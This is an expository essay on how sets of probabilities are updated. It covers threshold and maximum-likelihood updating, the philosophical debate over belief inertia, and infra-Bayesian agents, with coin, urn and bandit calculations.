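The maximum-likelihood rule keeps only the priors that gave the evidence the highest probability and updates those by Bayes' rule. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) derives it from axioms about preferences. The paper also derives an update rule for non-additive probabilities, where the probabilities of an event and its complement need not sum to 1. The two rules agree when a person's beliefs can be represented both by a set of priors and by non-additive probabilities.

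Suppose a person has vacuous beliefs about a coin's chance of heads, θ, and sees nine heads and one tail. The probability of the sequence, θ⁹(1 − θ), is highest at θ = 0.9, where it is about 0.039. A prior that puts any weight on other values gives the sequence a lower probability, so maximum likelihood updating keeps only the point mass at 0.9. The lower and upper probabilities of heads on the next toss are then both 0.9.

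Threshold updating is less drastic. If L(θ) is the probability of the evidence when the chance is θ, a prior P survives when

∫ L(θ) dP(θ) ≥ α × (the highest value that any prior in the set gives),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives the maximum-likelihood rule, and letting it approach 0 gives element-wise updating. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider built a rule of this kind into their 2007 theory of learning and choice over time.

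With α = 0.15, the point mass at θ survives if θ⁹(1 − θ) is at least 0.15 × 0.0387, or about 0.0058. This holds for θ between 0.63 and 0.994. Because 1/L(θ) is convex, the posterior mean of any surviving prior, including one that spreads its weight over several chances, lies between the same limits.

| Set and rule | 9 heads in 10 tosses | 90 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous, element-wise | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
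| Vacuous, threshold α = 0.01 | 0.45 to 0.9996 | 0.79 to 0.97 |
| Vacuous, threshold α = 0.15 | 0.63 to 0.994 | 0.83 to 0.95 |
| Vacuous, maximum likelihood | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| IDM with s = 2, element-wise | 0.75 to 0.92 | 0.88 to 0.90 |

The threshold intervals narrow more slowly than those of the imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM). Each prior in the IDM averages over the possible chances, so the model's interval covers only the range of those averages. The threshold interval contains every chance that still fits the data reasonably well.

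Threshold updating also works when observations can be mistaken, a possibility that stops the IDM from learning. Suppose ten patients test negative on a test that is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Starting from vacuous beliefs about the proportion who are ill, the threshold rule with α = 0.15 gives the next patient a probability of illness between 0 and 0.175, compared with an upper limit of 0.173 if the test were infallible. The ten results have a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ under the IDM's most extreme priors, which put almost all their weight on nearly everyone being ill, and 0.90 under the best prior. The rule therefore discards the extreme priors for any reasonable α.

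The grouping of colours doesn't affect the result either, at least when observations are accurate. After Walley's six draws, one of them red, α = 0.15 gives red a probability between 0.01 and 0.55, whether the possible colours are listed as "red" and "not red" or as red and a hundred others. Changing the updating rule in this way makes it possible to start with vacuous probabilities and still learn from fallible data, which no restriction on the prior set could do.

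### The price of discarding priors

The maximum-likelihood rule is as overconfident as Haldane's prior. After one toss that lands heads, the rule keeps only the point mass at θ = 1, so the person is certain of heads. That prior gives tails probability zero, so it cannot be updated if the next toss lands tails. After nine heads and a tail, the rule gives heads a probability of 0.9 only if the person applies it to all ten tosses at once.

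Threshold updating has a milder form of this problem. Suppose the nine heads come first and the person applies the rule with α = 0.15 after each toss. After the first head, the rule removes chances below 0.15. After the final tail, it removes chances above about 0.87, because they give a tail less than 0.15 times the probability that the best surviving prior gives it. The remaining interval for heads is roughly 0.15 to 0.87, which excludes the observed frequency of 0.9. The result also depends on the order of the tosses, since the point mass at 0.86 survives if the tail comes last but not if it comes first.

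Epstein and Schneider avoid this by testing the original priors against the whole record each time, so a discarded prior can return and the order of the tosses makes no difference. But the current credal set no longer determines how the person should respond to new evidence, since they must also remember the priors they have discarded. The statistician Marco Cattaneo's likelihood-based approach includes this information in the belief state, which is a set of distributions with the relative likelihood of each.

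Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, objects to thresholds because they make the order of evidence matter and may discard every prior. The second objection applies only to a fixed cut-off, since a cut-off defined relative to the prior that gives the evidence the highest probability cannot discard every prior. For example, no prior gives the ten tosses a probability above 0.039, so a fixed cut-off of 0.05 would discard them all.

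Discarding priors can also make a person abandon earlier plans. Suppose a person with vacuous beliefs will be offered a one-euro bet at even odds that the next toss lands heads, but only if the first ten tosses are nine heads followed by a tail. Before the tosses, if they choose the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward (maximin), they plan to refuse, because a plan to accept has an expected loss of about 0.00004 euros if θ is about 0.445, while refusing costs nothing. After the tosses, the expected gain is 0.80 euros under the maximum-likelihood rule and at least 0.26 euros under the threshold rule with α = 0.15. The person accepts, although beforehand they would have paid a tiny sum to make the bet unavailable.

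In this example, an agent who uses element-wise updating sticks to the plan and refuses the bet whatever the evidence. In other problems, element-wise updating combined with maximin can also reverse plans, which is why infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that reason with sets of distributions, uses a different update. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* proposes a maximum-likelihood rule meant to limit the reversals. The decision maker has a benchmark prior, which guides choices before any information arrives, and a wider set of plausible priors. New information moves the benchmark within the plausible set by maximum likelihood, keeping behaviour as consistent as possible with earlier preferences.

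Heyen (2014) found another anomaly in Epstein and Schneider's theory. Under common conditions, their decision maker prefers to bet on the unknown urn, even though maximin is supposed to model ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Discarding priors can cause this. Suppose someone chose the proportion of red marbles in one bag from a known uniform distribution, and nobody knows how a second bag was filled. Each bag then yields nine red marbles and one blue. The next marble from the first bag is red with probability 10/12, or about 0.83. For the second bag, the maximum-likelihood rule gives 0.9, and a threshold rule gives a lower probability above 0.83 whenever α is greater than about 0.83. The decision maker is then more confident of drawing red from the bag they knew less about, because the rule has removed the pessimistic priors. Heyen proposes two modifications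 that avoid the anomaly.

Statisticians can partly justify setting α to 0.15, because in large samples an interval built with this cut-off contains the true chance about 95 per cent of the time. The rate can be lower in small samples. For a fair coin tossed ten times, the interval contains 1/2 only if there are three to seven heads, which happens 89 per cent of the time. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework* (2022) uses all levels at once, so the person's beliefs don't depend on the choice of one level. It starts from a vacuous prior and produces a credal set in which every distribution gives the 95 per cent plausibility region a probability of at least 0.95, with a corresponding guarantee at every other level.

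Even a well-justified α may not describe how people learn. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* notes that Epstein and Schneider's decision maker eventually learns the truth about an urn, but that an experiment found lasting violations of Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, outcomes that two options share should not affect the choice between them. The paper instead tests priors by an expected log-likelihood, a test that can leave some ambiguity forever.

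A proof that element-wise updating is the only rational rule might avoid these costs, but the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's proof for a single prior does not establish this for sets of priors. He required an update to assign probability 1 to the evidence and to give equivalent answers when the same problem is described in different terms. For a single prior, only Bayesian conditioning satisfies both requirements. *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) extends them to sets of distributions, but there the maximum-likelihood rule satisfies them too. It makes the evidence certain, and it depends only on the probabilities that the priors give to the evidence, which do not change when the problem is redescribed.

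### Joyce's case for imprecise credences

Philosophers have mostly kept element-wise updating and argued about which sets of priors a rational person can have. James Joyce defends credal sets by arguing that beliefs should not go beyond the evidence. Vallinder illustrates the view with three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first holds fifty black and fifty white, the second holds black and white in unknown proportions, and the third could hold any colours. A credence of exactly 1/2 in black is right for the first urn. For the other two, Joyce thinks any single number would amount to pretending to have evidence, and that the person's credal set should instead contain every probability function compatible with what they know.

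An unknown chance does not always call for a wide interval. In one of Joyce's examples, someone draws a coin from an urn in which every biased coin has a counterpart with the opposite bias. The drawn coin's chance of heads could be anything, but every prior compatible with this setup is symmetrical around 1/2, so the probability of heads on the first toss is exactly 1/2.

But such knowledge does not remove inertia. If the coin then lands heads nine times in ten, the symmetrical priors give heads a probability anywhere from 1/2 to 1 on the next toss. The interval stays that wide even if the same pattern continues for a million tosses, so the person learns which way the coin is biased but not how strongly.

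### Rinard's urns

Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that complete ignorance never justifies the interval from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, an urn called GREEN contains only green marbles, and nothing is known about the contents of another urn, MYSTERY. A person should be more confident of drawing a green marble from GREEN than from MYSTERY. If this comparison must hold under every distribution in the credal set, none of them can give green from MYSTERY a probability of 1. A third urn holds a million marbles, all green except one, and the person should be more confident of green from this urn than from MYSTERY too. Every distribution must then give green from MYSTERY a probability below 0.999999, which rules out the interval from 0 to 1 even with its endpoints excluded.

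Rinard explicitly assumes that a person is more confident of one thing than another only if every prior in the set gives it a higher probability. Walley's interpretation of lower expectations as prices allows a different comparison. Suppose a ticket pays one euro if the marble is green. Someone with vacuous beliefs would pay one euro for a GREEN ticket and nothing for a MYSTERY ticket, which shows a clear difference in confidence. They would also swap MYSTERY for GREEN, since the swap cannot have a negative expected value and may have a positive one. But swapping MYSTERY for a ticket on the third urn could have an expected loss of a millionth of a euro, so their beliefs do not determine whether they should swap. That reluctance is odd for someone who knows nothing about MYSTERY, so Rinard's argument keeps some force here.

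Rinard's second argument is about learning. The marbles in an urn are either all green or one-tenth green, and a person has vacuous beliefs about which. After four billion green draws, element-wise updating still leaves the probability that all the marbles are green ranging from 0 to 1. If the initial range were 0.00001 to 0.99999, each green draw would multiply the lower odds by ten, and seven would raise the lower probability to 0.99. Rinard mentions this narrower range as one accurate description of a rational person's attitude, but she denies that any exact endpoints are correct.

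Threshold updating answers the second argument without excluding anything at the start. With α = 0.15, the lower probability of the all-green hypothesis is 0.37 after one green marble, 0.94 after two and 0.994 after three. Threshold updating does not address the first argument, which concerns beliefs before any evidence.

### Vallinder's extension to everything

Joyce described a way to avoid inertia about a coin, though he did not endorse it. It requires every prior to give positive probability to every range of chances, and to give heads an initial probability between two limits, such as 0.1 and 0.9. Vallinder proves that this fails, because for any record of tosses and any number between the limits, some prior satisfies both conditions and gives that number as its updated probability of heads. After nine heads and one tail, for example, a beta prior with mean 0.14 and a total weight s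 of about 116 gives heads an updated probability of 0.2. For longer records, a prior with a larger s can have the same effect.

Vallinder then suggests that learning would be possible if the ratio of the two beta parameters were restricted to between 1/m and m. This cannot be right, because the ratio determines only the mean. With m = 9, the mean again lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the set still contains the prior with s = 116, along with others whose s is much larger. Learning requires a limit on s, such as the one the IDM imposes.

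Vallinder argues more broadly that inertia affects nearly all beliefs. On Joyce's view, a person's credal set must contain all and only the functions compatible with their evidence, and Vallinder takes compatibility to be objective. Before any evidence, almost every function is compatible. The best-known constraint is the Principal Principle, which requires a credence of x in an event on learning that its objective chance is x. But this constrains only conditional probabilities, as do rules for deferring to experts and for using physical symmetries. Vallinder therefore concludes that the initial interval for every contingent proposition runs from 0 to 1, with or without its endpoints.

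A maximal interval is then hard to narrow. A person could learn a coin's chance from its symmetry, but only if they already believed that its size and the time of day make no difference. They could defer to an expert, but they would first need a reason to think that the person is an expert. Vallinder concludes that a proposition keeps its maximal interval unless the evidence entails it or its negation. For example, someone who has often eaten with a friend could not even say that the chance that the friend will order an extremely hot curry tonight is below 0.9.

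A shorter argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose evidence E entails neither a proposition P nor its negation. If the initial interval for "P and E" reaches up to 1, some function in the set gives "P and E" a probability close to 1, and after conditioning on E that function still gives P a probability close to 1. If the initial interval for "not P and E" also reaches up to 1, the same reasoning shows that the lower end of the updated interval for P is 0.

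This route also shows that Vallinder's premise is flawed, because maximal imprecision can't hold for every contingent proposition. Under the Principal Principle, the unconditional probability of "the coin has chance 1/2 of heads and lands heads" can never exceed 1/2. Vallinder's argument still applies to evidence that is not about chances, which is most of the evidence anyone has.

The other crucial assumption is that the set must contain every compatible function. Vallinder thinks a person should give this up and may choose a smaller set, with some freedom over how cautious to be. That removes inertia, but it weakens Joyce's complaint against single priors, since both views now allow people to go beyond their evidence. *Evidentialism inertia and imprecise probability* states the dilemma in similar terms, as a choice between giving too little weight to almost all evidence and abandoning the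 principle that beliefs should reflect only the evidence. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds the worry that inertia can make a person's beliefs depend on whether they thought of a new possibility before or after gathering their evidence.

### Constraints on the whole set

Vallinder's argument admits functions to the credal set one at a time, so the set includes any function that nothing excludes. Sarah Moss rejects this approach in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (2021), arguing that the norms of rationality can apply to a credal set as a whole. Benavoli and Zaffalon's learning requirement is one such norm. The set of all priors with full support violates it even though each member learns, so testing the members one by one could not detect the failure.

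If there are norms of this kind, a set may have to leave out some priors even though none of them is irrational by itself. It then no longer follows that every prior must be included because none is excluded individually. The learning requirement doesn't determine which priors to leave out, since the IDM meets it with s = 1, 2 and 9. The limits on near-ignorance also still apply under element-wise updating, whatever norms were used to choose the set. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not an issue for a large class of imprecise credences, but that class cannot include near-ignorant sets that must learn from fallible data.

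### Accepting inertia

Some defenders of credal sets don't see inertia as a problem. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) lists Walley among those who regard it as a plain consequence of starting with total imprecision. Joyce's reason for accepting it is that "a prerequisite for learning is to have prior views" about how data should change one's beliefs, and someone who knows nothing about a coin has no such views.

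This is convincing for a person whose beliefs are vacuous about whole sequences of tosses, and who sees no connection between past and future tosses. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (2012) even requires, as a minimal condition on any conditioning rule, that vacuous beliefs stay vacuous. The maximum-likelihood rule meets this requirement. After ten tosses, it keeps the distributions that gave those ten results probability 1, and the probabilities these assign to each possible result of the eleventh toss range from 0 to 1.

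Joyce's reason is weaker when the person knows that the coin has a fixed chance of heads, because they then know the likelihood of the data under each possible chance. For every prior that gives weight to both 0.9 and 0.001, nine heads and one tail multiply the odds of 0.9 against 0.001 by about 4 × 10²⁵. The person lacks only the starting odds. Element-wise updating uses the likelihoods within each prior, while threshold updating also uses them to compare priors.

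*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* treats inertia as a defect and makes the comparison differently, by adding second-level weights that express confidence about which first-level probabilities best describe the process. Its claim that this effectively eliminates inertia at the highest levels rests partly on a conjecture. Vallinder also considers such weights promising. After 500 heads and 500 tails, for example, a person could be more confident that the probability of heads lies between 0.48 and 0.52 than that it exceeds 0.6, even if the credal set still runs from 0 to 1. But the weights need starting values too, and if the person is completely ignorant about those and updates them element-wise, the same inertia occurs at the second level.

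## What an infra-Bayesian agent does with an ignorant prior

Threshold updating allows a person with vacuous beliefs to learn, but it can make them abandon earlier plans. Infra-Bayesianism has an update rule that makes an agent keep to its plans. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, presented the theory in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). The theory combines credal sets with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Whether an ignorant agent learns under the infra-Bayesian update rule depends on the reward it would have received if the evidence had been different.

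### A world outside the agent's hypotheses

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior over possible worlds, and the usual proofs that it will learn to act well assume that one of them is the true world. This assumption is called realizability. Kosoy and Appel argue that it fails for any agent in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself, and perhaps more complicated agents, so no hypothesis the agent has the computing power to use can describe all of it. Brittany Gelb's later introduction, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), gives the same motivation.

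A world too complicated to describe may still have simple regularities. Kosoy and Appel give the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every other bit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern the agent could compute. Any single distribution over such sequences must assign probabilities to the unpredictable bits, and these may be badly wrong. A credal set can instead contain every distribution in which every other bit is certain to be 0. The agent can learn that this set is correct without a correct hypothesis about the remaining bits.

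An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set of possible worlds, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which one is real, meaning it assigns them no probabilities. It chooses by maximin, as if an opponent, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, picked the worst world. adamShimi (2021) explains in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* that a guarantee about expected reward needs either probabilities for the worlds or an assumption of this kind. If no such opponent exists, the agent still does at least as well as the guarantee.

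### Remembering the other branches

Kosoy and Appel use a game to show why element-wise updating is unsuitable for this agent. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible worlds. In COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side shown and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin shows tails, the agent earns 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, the agent earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

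Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. It earns 0.5 on average in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5. Naming the side shown would earn 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

Suppose the coin shows heads. Heads had probability one half in both worlds, so element-wise updating leaves the agent as uncertain as before. Each answer now earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two answers and may abandon its plan.

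To keep to the plan, the agent has to remember what it would have earned on tails. That branch contributes 0.5 to the plan's expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts added back, "tails" is again worth at least 0.5 and "heads" only 0.25. The agent's best answer on heads therefore depends on what it planned to say on tails. If it had planned to say "heads" there, the contributions would be 0 and 0.25, and its best answer on heads would be "heads".

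An infradistribution stores this information. In place of each probability distribution μ, it has a scaled measure λμ and an added constant b. If f is the reward that a policy earns in each possible history, the infradistribution values the policy at

the minimum over the set of λE(f) + b,

where E(f) is the expected value of f under μ. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

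When evidence arrives, the agent restricts each measure to the histories that agree with the evidence, without rescaling it to 1. A world that made the evidence improbable is left with a small scale, so the update keeps the comparison between worlds that element-wise updating discards. The agent also adds to b the expected reward from the histories that the evidence ruled out, using the function g for the reward in those histories. Finally, the agent shifts and rescales the whole set so that a reward of 0 everywhere has value 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere has value 1.

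With a single distribution, g adds the same constant to the value of every choice, so it makes no difference and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. With a set of distributions, the constants differ between members and can change which member is the worst case. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper, which also derives the maximum-likelihood rule, contains an equivalent rule.

### Nine heads and one tail

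Kosoy and Appel do not apply their update to a coin with an unknown chance of heads. The figures below come from a short calculation done for this report, not from a published source.

Take the vacuous credal set over the chances θ from 0 to 1, and write L(θ) = θ⁹(1 − θ) for the probability of nine heads and then a tail. Let g be a fixed reward between 0 and 1 that the agent would have received if the ten tosses had gone any other way. A ticket that pays 1 if the next toss lands heads then has the value L(θ)θ + (1 − L(θ))g under chance θ. After the shift and the rescaling, the lower probability of heads is

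[min(Lθ + (1 − L)g) − min((1 − L)g)] / [min(L + (1 − L)g) − min((1 − L)g)],

where each minimum is over θ. Priors that spread their weight over several chances do not change these minima, because each value is an average over θ.

If g is 1, the formula simplifies to

1 − max(L(1 − θ)) / max(L).

The maximum of L is 0.0387, at θ = 0.9, and the maximum of L(1 − θ) is 0.0054, at θ = 9/11. The lower probability of heads is therefore 1 − 0.0054/0.0387, or about 0.86. The upper probability, which is one minus the lower probability of tails, equals max(Lθ)/max(L), or about 0.90. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, the interval is 0.896 to 0.900, so the agent has learned despite starting with vacuous beliefs.

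The coin with a 0.001 chance of heads is still in the set, but it is no longer the worst case. Under that coin, the observed tosses were so improbable that the agent would almost certainly have received the maximum reward of 1. The worst coins are now those that made the observed tosses likely, because the agent risks a lower reward only under those coins.

If g is 0, the denominator is the lowest value of L. This is 0 because the sequence is impossible when θ is 0 or 1, so the update is undefined. More generally, when g is 0 the denominator is the lower probability of the evidence, so the update is also undefined in the imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM), where every colour starts with a lower probability of 0.

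Restricting the chance of heads to the range from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the update possible, but after nine heads in ten tosses, the lower probability of heads is still 0.1 and the upper probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1. The agent therefore treats the coin as one that lands tails nine times in ten, which is worse than inertia. When the agent has nothing to gain in the other branches, the worst coin is the one that made the observed tosses least likely, and its value is so low that the other coins don't affect the result.

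| Update | Chances from 0 to 1 | Chances from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Element-wise | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Infra-Bayesian, g = 1 | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Infra-Bayesian, g = 0 | undefined | 0.1 |

With g = 1, the agent can also learn from fallible observations. In the earlier example, ten patients all test negative on a test with a 1 per cent error rate. If the agent starts with vacuous beliefs about the proportion who are ill, it then gives the next patient a probability of illness between 0 and 0.035, almost the same range as if the test were infallible. The likelihood is positive everywhere, as in the theorem of Piatti and colleagues, but their theorem concerns element-wise updating, so it does not apply here.

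The drawback of g = 1 is overconfidence, as with the maximum-likelihood rule. After one toss that lands heads, the lower probability of heads is 0.75, compared with a probability of 2/3 under the uniform prior and a lower probability of 1/3 in the IDM with s = 2.

### When nothing else is at stake

To keep to its plans, the agent must set g to the reward its policy would have earned in the other branches, so it can't choose g for the inferences it gives. In many ordinary bets, this reward is what the agent already has, which is neither the best possible reward nor the worst.

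Suppose the agent's current wealth doesn't depend on the tosses. If they come up nine heads and a tail, someone offers it a ticket that pays one euro if the next toss lands heads. When the chance of heads is θ, planning to buy the ticket at price p changes the agent's expected wealth by L(θ)(θ − p), where L(θ) is the probability of getting nine heads and a tail. For any positive price, this is negative when θ is between 0 and p, so buying lowers the worst-case expected wealth and the agent refuses. If the chances range only from 0.1 to 0.9, it pays at most 10 cents.

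An agent with element-wise updating would pay these same prices, so this agent also shows belief inertia. Tiny losses deter it, as they did for the even-odds bet on heads, because maximin ignores the much larger gains under other coins. If the maximum reward is one euro, an agent that would have received that maximum in the other branches prefers the same ticket to a sure half euro.

Two agents can thus start with the same credal set, see the same tosses and bet differently because of what they stood to gain had the tosses come out differently. This is reasonable for agents that want to carry out the best plan they could have made in advance. However, an updated infradistribution then reflects those possible gains as well as beliefs, so its lower probabilities do not summarize what the evidence supports.

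### Three bandits

An agent that follows a good plan can act on evidence even if element-wise updating would leave its beliefs unchanged. A two-armed bandit shows when this happens. In each round the agent pulls one of two arms, and each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own fixed, unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The pair (0.3, 0.7) denotes a bandit whose first and second arms give the reward with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, respectively.

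Suppose the agent knows only that the bandit is either (0.3, 0.7) or (0.7, 0.3). If it ignores the results of its pulls, it can guarantee at most 0.5 per round, by choosing between the arms at random. It can instead pull arm 1 eleven times, then stay with arm 1 if it paid at least six times and switch permanently to arm 2 otherwise. In either world, this finds the better arm with 92 per cent probability and earns an average of about 0.67 per round from then on. Over enough rounds, the maximin policy must therefore use the results of its pulls to choose between the arms.

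Under element-wise updating, the probability that arm 1 is better would still range from 0 to 1 after those eleven pulls, so an agent that applied maximin afresh in the last round would pick an arm at random, whatever it had seen. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this because the added constants let the agent judge each choice by its effect on the whole plan.

If the agent is completely ignorant about both arms, their chances of paying can be any pair of numbers between 0 and 1. Both chances may be 0, so every policy guarantees exactly 0. Maximin therefore ranks all policies equally, and the agent may explore but has no reason to. Excluding the extreme values, as Piatti and colleagues proposed for the IDM, doesn't help. If each chance must be at least δ, both may equal δ, so every policy guarantees exactly δ per round. Infra-Bayesians avoid this problem by using a prior over several hypotheses,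 each with its own credal set.

Partial knowledge can even rule out exploration. Suppose the agent knows only that arm 1 pays out with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a chance between 0.4 and 0.8. In the worst case the chances are 0.3 and 0.4, and any policy that might ever try arm 1 earns less on average than always pulling arm 2. The maximin agent therefore never tries arm 1. If the chances are really 0.7 and 0.4, it misses out on an average of 0.3 every round.

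Accepting a slightly lower guarantee would prevent this. Over 10,000 rounds, the maximin policy guarantees an expected total of 4,000. An agent that tried each arm 500 times and then kept to the one that had given more reward would guarantee about 3,940, and if the bandit were (0.7, 0.4), its expected total would be about 6,850 instead of 4,000. The maximin rule still selects the first policy because it compares policies only by their guaranteed totals.

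In all three cases, the maximin agent explores only if the information would raise its reward in the worst world. The information would do so with the pair of mirror-image bandits, because neither arm is good in both. In the other two examples, a single world is the worst for the agent, and knowing the chances would not raise its reward there.

### A working implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, such as bandits. An infradistribution is an infinite set, but the program stores only a finite list of its corner points, because those are enough to find a minimum. The update maps straight lines to straight lines and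 never creates new corners, so the program only needs to update the points on the list.

The program can combine hypotheses in two ways. A classical mixture weights them and averages over them, as a Bayesian would. A Knightian mixture puts them in a set without weights, and the agent evaluates the set by its worst member. In each round, the agent computes the worst-case value of every policy on a list of candidates, acts on the best one and updates on the result. As a check, Aryal and colleagues gave the agent a single measure, with no Knightian uncertainty. In four bandits, its choices and regret were identical to those of an ordinary Bayesian agent. Regret here is the expected reward an agent loses by not following the best policy for the true world.

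In one of their experiments, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism sets new chances in every round, within the ranges 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8. The agent always pulls arm 2. Aryal and colleagues note that it would do so even if arm 1 repeatedly paid more, and they call this "the correct behavior under Knightian uncertainty". The mechanism could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its chance as soon as the agent switched.

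The defence is sound for this mechanism, because past results carry no information about the next round. It does not extend to a bandit with fixed chances, where past pulls are evidence about future ones. The maximin agent follows the same policy there, ignoring arm 1, and so misses something it could have learned.

The infra-Bayesian agent's worst-case regret in this experiment is 0.3 per round, which occurs when the chances are always (0.7, 0.4). A Bayesian agent whose prior makes it always pull arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5 per round, when the chances are always (0.3, 0.8). But Aryal and colleagues gave their Bayesian agents priors concentrated on single corners of the permitted range, and they acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. The experiment therefore shows that maximin avoids the danger of a badly chosen prior, but it doesn't show a general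 advantage over Bayesian agents.

### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues designed another experiment to show an agent that learns despite Knightian uncertainty. The bandit's two arms pay with probabilities (0.3, 0.7) or (0.7, 0.3), with each pair equally likely, and the world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the agent occasionally loses 1,000 when it pulls the arm that pays more often. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary prior probabilities for which arm pays more often, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky.

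The reported figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trap has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and so adds 9.6 to expected regret. The table gives results for agents that always take the action with the highest current value.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
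| 99% | Bayesian, prior for risk 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior for risk 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior for risk 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

When risk is common, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior. Its median regret equals the loss from one pull of the trap. The Bayesian with the wrong prior expects a safe world, and its median regret equals the loss from about 63 pulls. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts on it, reduces the wrong-prior Bayesian's median regret only to 595.2.

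That Bayesian, however, began 99 per cent sure that the world was safe, so it was not ignorant about the risk. Once an agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, that arm has the higher expected reward only if the probability of a risky world is below 4 per cent. A Bayesian who thought the two kinds of world equally likely would therefore also have avoided the trap.

Caution adds a lot of regret when risk is rare. A regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the poorer arm in 100 rounds, each adding 0.4. The median does not reflect the few runs in which the Bayesian met a trap, but these would not reverse the comparison. The Bayesian's regret in a risky world cannot exceed 960, and only one world in a hundred is risky, so such worlds add at most 9.6 to its average.

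In these safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did learn which arm gave a reward more often, but it then avoided that arm in case it was a trap. It could learn this because it had ordinary prior probabilities for the two arms. It had no prior probability for whether the world was safe, and no number of pulls without a catastrophe can prove that there is no trap.

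## Priors over partial hypotheses, regret and learnability

Infra-Bayesian agents normally combine ordinary probabilities with Knightian uncertainty, as the agent in the trap bandit did. The agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses, each of which describes part of the world and leaves the rest ambiguous. It works out the worst case under each hypothesis and averages the results, weighted by probability. A very pessimistic hypothesis therefore lowers the average without hiding the differences between policies under the other hypotheses.

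### Laws

An environment is a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to the agent. It gives a probability for each possible next observation after any sequence of actions and observations. A policy and an environment together determine a probability distribution over whole histories.

A law is a partial hypothesis that assigns each policy a credal set of distributions over histories. The credal set usually comes from a set of environments that the agent cannot tell apart in advance. Kosoy and Appel define hypotheses through policies because different sets of environments can give each policy the same credal set. Suppose an agent will press one of two buttons once, and a working button turns on a light. One set of environments contains one where both buttons work and one where neither does. Another set contains the two environments where exactly one button works. Under both sets,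 the light may or may not come on whichever button the agent presses, so they give the same law.

The law "even-numbered bits are 0, the rest is arbitrary" describes Kosoy and Appel's sequence in which every other bit is 0. Suppose the agent guesses each bit before it appears, earning 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that guesses 0 on the even-numbered bits is right at least half the time. It can't guarantee more, because Murphy can make every odd-numbered bit differ from the agent's guess.

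Murphy can do this because, as *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* says, he can read the agent's mind and knows its full policy from the start. Choosing guesses by coin toss would help only if he had no access to the coin. Kosoy and Appel therefore consider only deterministic policies and treat any random number generator as part of the environment, where it could be biased, insecure or missing.

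### Regret against a law

To compare policies over an endless sequence of rounds, the agent multiplies the reward in round t by (1 − γ)γ^(t − 1), where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and adds up the results. These weights sum to 1, so the total is a weighted average of the rewards. It depends mainly on the first 1/(1 − γ) rounds, which are the agent's effective horizon. With γ = 0.999, the horizon is 1,000 rounds.

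Let V(π, Λ) be the lowest expected total that policy π can receive under the law Λ. The regret of π against Λ is

Reg(π, Λ) = max V(π′, Λ) − V(π, Λ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Regret against a law is therefore a difference between two guarantees, and a policy with no regret may still earn much less than it could have in the real world. The maximin agent that never tried arm 1 of its bandit, for example, had zero regret against the law describing that bandit, even if arm 1 was really the better arm.

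An agent can have zero regret even if it ignores a pattern it knows. Suppose an agent guesses 0 on every odd-numbered bit. On the next even-numbered bit, it guesses 0 if its last guess was wrong and 1 if its last guess was right. Under the even-bits law, exactly one guess in each pair is correct, whatever the odd bits are. No policy can guarantee more, so this one has zero regret. But if every bit happens to be 0, the agent is right only half the time, while always guessing 0 would always be right.

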